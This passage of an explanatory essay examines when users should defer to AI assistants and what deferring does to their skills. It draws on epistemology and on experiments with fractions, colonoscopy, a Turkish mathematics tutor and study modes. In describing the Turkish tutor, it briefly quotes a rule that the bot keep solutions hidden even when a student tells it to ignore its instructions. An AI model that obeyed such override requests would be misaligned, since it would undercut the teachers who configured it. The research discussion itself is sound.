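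She can gain more if she knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose that for one question in twenty she has seen an amendment to the contract that the assistant hasn't, and that on those questions the assistant does no better than a coin toss. Those questions then account for half of all its mistakes. If she decides them herself and gets 95% right, overall accuracy rises to just over 97%. She might do equally well by pasting the amendment into the chat, and then she would no longer have a reason to overrule the assistant.

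The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If relying on a wrong answer is *k* times as bad for her as rejecting a correct one, the threshold of 1/19 becomes *k*/19. Once *k* is above about eight, even her unaided opinion is enough to justify rejecting the answer. With the 99% assistant, *k* has to be above about 42. For a clause that protects her company from a ruinous lawsuit, *k* could easily be higher than either number.

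Finally, she has to know how accurate the assistant is. If she wrongly believes it is right 60% of the time, she will trust her own answers instead and stay at 70%. An assistant that honestly reports its 95% accuracy therefore gives her a reason to defer more, unless she had overestimated it. It could also tell her which answers are doubtful. Suppose nine-tenths of its answers are 99% reliable and the other tenth only 59%, which still averages 95%. She can then answer the doubtful tenth herself and reach about 96%, but she has even less reason to question the rest.

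### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what a rational user should do with her own reasons once she has the assistant's answer. One view comes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks whether subjecting one's will to another's can be justified. He answers, roughly, that an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following it than by trying to work out those reasons themselves. Its directives then replace their own judgment.

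Linda Zagzebski applies this to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes, their belief should replace my other reasons rather than be added to them. She considers this compatible with autonomy, because a person who governs herself well will see when someone else is a better guide.

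The main argument for replacement is the authority's track record. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a handbook chapter on the debate, quotes Raz's claim that when he defers, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". This is true of the office worker. If she instead sided with herself in a random half of her disagreements with the adviser, she would be right only 82.5% of the time.

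If she adds her own reasons to the assistant's answer by Bayes' rule, and is equally reliable on every question, she will still side with the assistant in every disagreement and be right 95% of the time overall. If she replaces her reasons with the assistant's answer, she is 95% sure of every answer. If she adds them, she is 98% sure when the two of them agree and 89% sure when they don't. That is more accurate, and she can better judge when to call the lawyer. The assistant's track record is a good reason to follow its answers, but she should still use her own reasons to judge how likely each answer is to be right.

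Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's belief and an independent reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. Defenders of replacement object that the authority has often considered that reason already, so a layperson who adds it counts it twice. Whether she counts it twice depends on what the authority tells her. If an assistant gives a well-calibrated probability that already takes her reason into account, her reason adds nothing. If it only says "yes", she can't tell how strong the evidence was, so her reason may still add something.

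Authorities can also overlook things. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly over one point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet on a different route was enough, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, though he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his calculation. The office worker can at least ask her assistant whether it has taken her reasons into account.

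Constantin and Grundmann, who defend replacement, reply that when a layperson has a method as good as the authority's, the question falls outside the authority's domain. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, but the layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing, she can trust her eyes. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when the layperson does see the comet, which is absurd. Both sides agree that the layperson shouldn't ignore what she saw.

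A harder problem is that people may choose the wrong authority. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone raised among extremists may conscientiously judge that an extremist leader is the best guide to the truth, and replacement gives them no way to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that this is a problem only if believing someone to be an authority is enough to make them one. On his preferred definition, an authority must actually know more, but he admits that this doesn't help people who choose the wrong one. The participants who trusted a faulty chatbot about film details had the same problem.

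### Lange's version for AI

Zagzebski's argument can extend to machines because, according to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, she allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange rejects this extension and argues that users should add the AI's view to their own reasons rather than replace those reasons with it. He thinks replacement is riskier with opaque systems that have good track records, because users may assume the AI has already considered everything they know.

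His rule is to defer to a proven AI unless one of four things is true:

- The question is outside the area in which the AI has been validated.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The office worker's ordinary disagreement with her assistant isn't on this list, because she isn't as reliable as the assistant. So in most cases she would do what a defender of replacement would do.

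Lange claims that one advantage of his account is that experts keep their skills, because they have to stay engaged to notice the exceptions. But noticing exceptions already takes skill, and experts get less practice at overruling the assistant as it improves. At most one answer in twenty is worth overruling with the 95% assistant, and at most one in a hundred with the 99% assistant. Lange's rule would protect an expert's skill only if she worked out her own answer each time, which the rule doesn't require.

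He also argues that accuracy is a reason to keep humans in control, apart from any moral reason. This holds for a reviewer who has seen the amendment or can meet the 1/19 standard, but one who goes by her own opinion would lower accuracy from 95% to 70%. The argument for human control is better when applied to the system as a whole, because somebody has to establish that the assistant is right 95% of the time and recheck this as laws change. Checking 400 random answers would give a figure accurate to within about two percentage points, and one such audit could serve every user.

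The third advantage of Lange's account, that it explains when distrust is reasonable, is the strongest. If nobody has tested the assistant on contracts, she has no reason to assume the 95% figure applies, and if she has good reason to think it is right less than 70% of the time, she should trust herself. Lange thinks few current systems meet his conditions for deference. But this advantage is temporary, because under the same account distrust becomes unreasonable once a system meets them.

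### When deference is a loss

So far only the share of correct answers has mattered, but some questions have no answer that is correct for everyone. Suppose the office worker asks whether to take a better-paid job far from her parents. The assistant may predict her salary and commute very accurately, but that doesn't settle how much those things should matter to her. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to those of the person delegating. An assistant that knows more than she does but gives more weight to money could give her worse advice than a less informed friend.

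Asking only for facts and weighing them herself may not solve this. *Behavioural feasible set* also draws on a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If the assistant selects three options and describes the trade-offs, it may have settled much of the question before she chooses.

Zagzebski is more open to deference here and defends authority in morality and religion. One of her tests is whether a belief taken from an authority is more likely to survive one's conscientious reflection than a belief one works out alone. The office worker could apply that test without an answer key, but she would have to do the reflecting herself.

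People may also want to do some things themselves even when a machine would do them well. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants treated how much of the work an AI should do as a separate question from who should make the important decisions, and their answers depended partly on how much they valued taking part in the activity. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday loses that enjoyment by handing the planning over, even if the AI produces a better itinerary.

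Deference is also more dangerous when mistakes stay hidden. Suppose a change in the law lowers the assistant's accuracy from 95% to 80%. If the office worker never finds out which answers were wrong, her only clue is that she disagrees with it more often, in 38% of cases instead of 32%. She would need roughly 240 questions to clearly distinguish that rise from chance. If she has stopped forming her own opinions, she doesn't have even that clue. Lange makes the related point that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's mistakes.

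Deferring to an assistant can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. If 25 people are each right 70% of the time, make independent mistakes and decide by majority vote, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an assistant that is right 95% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the vote only repeats the assistant's answer, so the group's accuracy falls to 95%. Real colleagues share many of their mistakes, so they would lose less than this. But whenever the assistant was wrong, everyone would be wrong together, and no colleague would be left to object. The group could have people vote before they consult the assistant, which would keep the benefit of independent votes and still let each person benefit from the assistant's accuracy.

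A user who defers can also lose understanding, which Jäger treats as a good separate from true belief. A person understands a subject when she grasps how its parts fit together and how much each reason counts. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong, not to swap their reasons for the teacher's conclusions. By this standard, a law student who copies 95 correct answers out of 100 has gained very little. The office worker may not mind if she only wants to send the email. How much either of them understands also depends on how the assistant behaves, since it can explain its reasoning or question theirs instead of giving a verdict.

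Delegation may be harmless when the user keeps control of the larger goal. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that someone can lose control at a lower level and still have it at a higher one. A delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers steer, but it still controls whether parcels arrive on time. Giving up some lower-level control may be necessary to achieve the larger goal.

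On this account, the office worker loses nothing important by letting the assistant interpret clauses if she can still decide what she wants from the contract, notice when the arrangement isn't working and change it. The assistant's work must also keep serving her goal, and she needs a way to cope when things go wrong. These conditions are a more useful test than the number of answers she accepts. But Chin and colleagues also warn that prolonged use of AI can erode people's ability to make decisions. If that happens, she could eventually lose control of the higher-level decisions by delegating the lower-level ones.

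Losing skill would matter most if the assistant became unavailable. Suppose the user's own accuracy falls from 70% to 60% because she is out of practice. On average she would still do better than someone who never used the assistant, unless it was unavailable more than 71% of the time. But the loss could still be serious if the assistant failed on the day of an important negotiation. She could stay in practice by answering one question in ten without it, which would lower her overall accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Or she could answer those questions herself before looking at the assistant's answers, which would take more time but not lower her accuracy. Whether this practice is worthwhile depends on how much skill people actually lose.

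## Fractions and colonoscopies: ability after the AI is taken away

When people do badly after researchers take the AI away, they may have lost a skill, never learned it, or become quicker to give up. For example, three lawyers might read a contract badly on a day when the assistant is down. One joined the firm after the assistant arrived and never learned to read contracts. Another used to read them well but is out of practice. The third still can, but after a year of instant answers she gives up by the second page.

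Only the out-of-practice lawyer fits premise 4, that judgment weakens when people do not exercise it. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* describes deskilling as the degradation of "previously acquired clinical competencies" through reduced independent practice, and she is the only one who fits that definition too. All three depend on the assistant, but the new lawyer needs teaching, the out-of-practice one needs practice, and the one who gives up may only need a reason to keep going.

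### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for the three randomized experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first experiment, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Just over half had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and participants did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone.

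Participants saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip problems. Their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence.

The second experiment used fractions again, and the third used reading comprehension questions like those on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the three final problems.

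| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The test and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group, but only six of the 191 in the AI group. The researchers therefore compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had most of its own.

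In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing all 667 participants on three easy problems before anyone had the chatbot. They excluded anyone who solved none, and the two groups then lost similar shares of their members, about 12% and 13%. This time the control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the chatbot.

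With these changes, the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The 6-point difference is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the 3-point difference in skipping could easily be (p = 0.24). Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hides an effect on people who used the chatbot mainly to get answers.

The difference in skipping was clearer in the reading experiment (p = 0.008), which also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. So the evidence that AI reduces persistence comes mostly from one experiment with a flawed comparison and another that analysed only 168 people. The evidence for worse performance is stronger, because all three experiments found it.

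### Missed practice or less effort

The control group probably did better because they had just practised, since adults are unlikely to forget how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had worked through about a dozen problems and seen corrections, and one of the three final problems exactly repeated an earlier one. Anyone who had copied the answers missed most of that practice, which makes them more like the lawyer who never learned than the lawyer who is out of practice.

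Skipped problems counted as wrong, so some of the difference also comes from people not trying. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group solved 83%, a gap of four points instead of six. This comparison doesn't fully separate ability from effort, because people are more likely to skip problems they find hard.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so that working alone feels like more effort. They also have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the chatbot and had no financial reason to continue. Paying for correct answers on the final problems would have helped test this, because people who could still do fractions might then have tried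 harder.

The researchers tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day.

### People who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot.

| | People | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end | Change in solve rate since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
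| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Had the chatbot but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who asked for answers did worse. The groups' pretest scores didn't differ by more than chance could explain. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

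People who had the chatbot but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group, although both groups had worked alone. With these numbers, the difference is unlikely to be chance, so the people who didn't use it were probably more able or more motivated in some way that three easy problems didn't reveal. People who asked for hints may have differed in the same way from people who asked for answers.

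The 11-point drop among people who asked for answers isn't clear evidence of lost skill either. Each pretest problem took one step, but two of the three final problems took more, so even people whose skill hadn't changed would probably do worse on the final problems.

Participants chose whether to ask the same chatbot for hints or answers, so even if hints are better, the study can't establish whether a developer could protect users by offering only hints. Researchers have to assign the kind of help at random to test that, as an experiment in Turkish schools did.

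### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Fifteen minutes is too short to test what happens to an expert's skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this over several months in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

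In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. For a trial already under way, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

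Before the doctors began using AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the AI was off. The estimated drop is six percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. They found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

This result matters for premise 6 because the system only marks suspicious spots on the screen and doesn't converse, explain itself or reassure the doctor. A developer might reduce its false alarms or delay the marks slightly, but could do little else to improve its conduct. If it made these doctors worse at working alone, good conduct isn't enough to prevent the harm.

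However, the study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors were no longer doing screening examinations, so they may not have been much busier overall. But this explanation raises another problem, because the patients may also have been different.

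The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But for more than a third of the patients, they didn't know the reason for the examination. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that some confounding probably remains.

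The results from days with AI add to this doubt. On those days, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. Both rates would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas, or if the doctors had started to search less carefully whether the AI was on or not.

The drop was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, so about two-thirds of the overall drop came from five people who started with unusually high rates. Such rates tend to fall back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest.

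### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if the drop was real and AI caused it, it would be poor evidence for premise 4, because the doctors kept practising without AI. They did 648 of these examinations unaided in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

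Budzyń and colleagues explain their result more by lost motivation than by lost skill. They assume that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen. Someone who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might keep waiting for them when the AI is unavailable.

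Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the drop more favourably in a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They call the change "skill reallocation", meaning doctors practise a task less when a machine reliably does it, and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors already worked without it on many days, and that didn't prevent the drop.

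Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. That measurement would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Shorter withdrawals would suggest less effort, while a loss of skill would be more plausible if doctors had searched for as long as before and found less.

In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

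### Longer studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is a prospective trial. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

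| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was detectably worse after the AI was gone. The AI had helped the less experienced doctors find more growths while it was on, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors weren't detectably better afterwards either.

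Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped.

But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a drop of about five points to a rise of about two, which includes an effect almost as large as the Polish one. AI didn't improve their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, in which case they were unlikely to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after the trial began, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden some loss.

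A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the idea that the harm lasts only while doctors are using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. AI was still in use there, as in Poland, but detection without it didn't decline over three years. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), which puts the number of doctors at 53. This study wasn't randomized either, and skills could have changed for other reasons over three years.

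*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Bainbridge's prediction that operators' skills would fade is still plausible, but these studies provide little evidence that this happens to experienced doctors.

### Whether weaker skill leads to more reliance

The cycle in premise 5 requires people to get worse at working without AI and then to rely on it more as a result. None of these studies measured that second step. Liu's participants couldn't get the chatbot back, and the Polish doctors couldn't choose when to use the AI because it was switched on and off by date.

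Liu and colleagues propose such a cycle. Each time someone hands over a task, working alone feels harder by comparison, which makes her more likely to hand over the next one. This version doesn't require any loss of skill, only a change in her expectations. Their experiments lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, and they say that only studies over many sessions could show whether the effect accumulates or fades.

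Two earlier results support parts of the cycle. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had to use a chatbot for two simple tasks chose it more often afterwards than people who had worked alone. They could still add 27 and 56, so reliance can grow while skill stays the same. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who scored lower on a reasoning test were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. That fits the claim that weaker skill leads to more reliance, but those people may have been weaker reasoners before they used a chatbot.

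Researchers could test the whole cycle by giving a randomly chosen group the assistant for several months, testing everyone without it, then offering it to everyone and seeing who uses it. If the people who had it first did worse alone and then used it more, the researchers would still have to check whether lost skill or habit explained the extra use.

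## One language model, two ways of helping: a mathematics class in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment in Turkey that assigned the kind of help at random, whereas people in the fractions experiments chose between hints and answers. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

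In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only a textbook and notes. The other two groups also had a GPT-4 chatbot, with a different version for each group. The plain version worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its hidden instructions included the problem and were to help the student and follow the student's requests carefully, so a student who asked for an answer usually got one.

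The tutor version had to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck, and it could not help until they did. It then had to point out any mistake and give the smallest possible hint, adding more only if the student still struggled. It could confirm a correct answer but never reveal the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions.

Teachers also gave the tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a student said the slope was 2, the tutor had to warn her that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope.

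The table covers the 839 students in the main analysis. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus that group's estimated difference from it.

| | Control (320 students) | Plain chatbot (242) | Tutor (277) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the chatbot if assigned | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, or 17%. Students with the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as the control group, who used a textbook, but about the same in the exam. The tutor's true effect on exam scores could plausibly be anywhere from a three-point loss to a two-point gain.

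The comparison between the two chatbots tests premise 6, that the assistant's behaviour makes no difference. Students with the tutor scored five points higher in the exam than students with the plain version. The main analysis compares each version only with the control group, but its margins of error suggest that this difference probably isn't due to chance either.

### Better behaviour or better answers

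Besides behaving differently from the plain chatbot, the tutor had the solutions to the 57 practice problems. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. The chatbot might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, in which case they needed a more accurate assistant rather than a better-behaved one.

The researchers argue that students with the plain chatbot were mostly copying. On problems where the chatbot often reasoned wrongly, these students did worse during practice, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although arithmetic errors should have been easier to catch. The message these students sent most often was "What is the answer?" Students with the tutor sent more messages, and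 over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

The same analysis estimates that a plain chatbot that never made mistakes would lower exam scores by 3.5 points, about two-thirds of the drop the real one caused. But the margin of error runs from a loss of nearly nine points to a gain of nearly two, so the experiment can't establish that such a chatbot would do harm. The error-free case is more relevant today, since newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did.

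The exam also came straight after practice and tested material that students were still learning. It therefore measured what they had failed to learn, not the decline in existing skills that premise 4 is about.

### A helper that reveals less

If the tutor worked simply by withholding information, a helper that reveals less should do less harm. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a helper should reveal in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*. Their helper was always correct. Their 132 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without the helper, then alone again.

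Participants could ask for help once per puzzle, but doing so lost them a fifth of the point they would earn for solving it. The helper then revealed the position of one randomly chosen object to some participants and of three to others. Wu and colleagues measured performance as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute.

People with the more informative helper performed better while they had it, and afterwards they did about as well on average as people who had never had a helper. The less informative helper didn't improve performance, and people who had used it did worse afterwards than those who had never had a helper. The evidence is weak, though. The p-value for that later drop is 0.08, and each group had only 42 to 47 people, so the study could easily have missed some later harm from the more informative helper.

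Wu and colleagues suggest that giving people a single position interrupted their reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes it only repeated information already in a clue. The Turkish tutor's hints, by contrast, were based on the student's attempt. Making students show their work may have protected them more than giving them less information did.

Results for the more informative helper also differed by initial ability. In the final phase, people who had started in the stronger half averaged 5.19 correct placements per minute if they had used this helper and 4.82 if they had had no helper. Those in the weaker half averaged 2.63 and 3.36, respectively. The weaker participants had asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and had spent less of their time working alone first.

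If this split is real, it supports part of the cycle in premise 5, because less skilled people relied more on the helper and then learned less. But each half contained only about 20 people per group. The gap between the halves was significant with the helper (p < 0.01) and nearly significant without it (p = 0.06), which doesn't establish that the helper widened the gap.

### Learners who use the same assistant differently

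In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. On a quiz they then took without AI, this half averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The programmers with the assistant weren't detectably faster on average, although all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

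From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How they used it | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
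| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. These groups are very small, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that people chose how to work. Better programmers may have asked better questions.

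The two people with the highest average began much like those who had the assistant write everything. The main difference was that they asked about the code afterwards. An assistant could encourage such questions by asking users to explain the code it has just written, but this one only responded to requests.

Ordinary chatbots can even help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT, also running GPT-4o. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the ChatGPT group scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, their lead was 3.9 points. Both groups had spent about the same time studying.

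Contractor and Reyes found from the chat logs that 61% of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9% had it do the work, and 27% did both. Those who had it do the work submitted much better essays than the control group, but they lost this advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. That comparison involves only a handful of students.

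ChatGPT could have written the whole essay in seconds, yet most of these students used it to understand the topic. This counts against the view that people inevitably hand over their work to a more capable assistant. But the students had reasons to learn, since their payment depended on their performance and they knew they would be tested.

### Changing the assistant or instructing the learner

Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which all learners used the same AI tool but a randomly chosen group was steered towards doing more of the thinking. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. The effect in the Turkish experiment was 0.18 standard deviations.

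But three of the six mainly changed what learners had to do or what advice they received. One required them to take notes, and two gave them written advice on using the AI. One of these two, *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), studied econometrics students at a Chilean university who could use an AI assistant designed for their course. The advice raised their scores by 0.22 standard deviations. In the other, the advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't raise their exam scores. A teacher can give such advice however the assistant behaves, so these experiments don't test premise 6.

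Two of the other studies clearly compared a tutoring version with an ordinary chatbot, and their results differ. Students who used the Turkish tutor got better exam scores than those who used the plain chatbot, while students who used the tutor tested by Bassner and colleagues gained about as much knowledge as those who used ChatGPT. A tutor's behavior can improve exam scores, but one successful experiment doesn't show how often it will.

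### Trials of study modes

AI companies now offer tools similar to the Turkish tutor. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini assistant. Both are meant to guide students through a problem with questions and explanations.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with access to study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used Google Search, YouTube and other resources without AI. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, although technical problems reduced some students' study time.

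Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a larger trial with 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes were supposed to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. Afterwards, they scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than classes with ordinary lessons, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, only 1,423 students had complete data, but dropout was unrelated to the kind of lesson.

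Google and OpenAI were both testing their own products, though Google hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. More importantly for premise 6, neither trial gave any group the ordinary chatbot, so students may have benefited from having AI at all rather than from the way it behaved. In Sierra Leone, students also worked in pairs on lessons their teachers had designed around Gemini.

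Students in Sierra Leone who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The split in Wu's puzzle experiment was similar, but that sample was much smaller. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading or computer skills limit how much other students gain. If so, a tutor that makes students explain their reasoning may be least useful to those who most need help.

### Students who just want the answer

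A student who wants answers can go to another assistant or, with ChatGPT, simply leave study mode. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT concedes the standard version can serve as an "answer machine". Students in the Turkish experiment couldn't switch, because their laptops gave them only the assigned chatbot and staff watched for other websites. The result therefore shows what a tutor does for students who keep using it.

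None of these trials measured how many students would switch. The nearest figures come from two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, in which some programmers were told not to use AI. In the first pilot, 35% of them used it anyway, and in the second, which had stricter warnings, about 25% did. The programmers were online workers paid a flat fee, with little reason to care how much they learned.

How often people ask a chatbot for answers varies a great deal. About 60% of people with a chatbot in the second fractions experiment mainly asked it for answers, while 36% of Contractor and Reyes's ChatGPT users had it do at least some of their work. In Sierra Leone, with a teacher in the room, students mainly sought direct answers in 5% of conversations. Students may not realise when getting answers makes them learn less. In Turkey, those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less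 than the control group.

Small obstacles might still keep some students from switching. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved similar puzzles, and some could give up points to see the position of one object at a time. Those who lost 0.1 points per request made 6.7 requests on average, and those who lost 0.18 made 3.3. From the first phase to the last, the 0.1-point group improved by 1.32 correct placements per minute, the 0.18-point group by 1.66, and people with no help by 1.95. These differences are only weakly significant, and opening another website isn't the same as losing points. But if the result holds, students may ask for fewer answers when getting them is slightly inconvenient.

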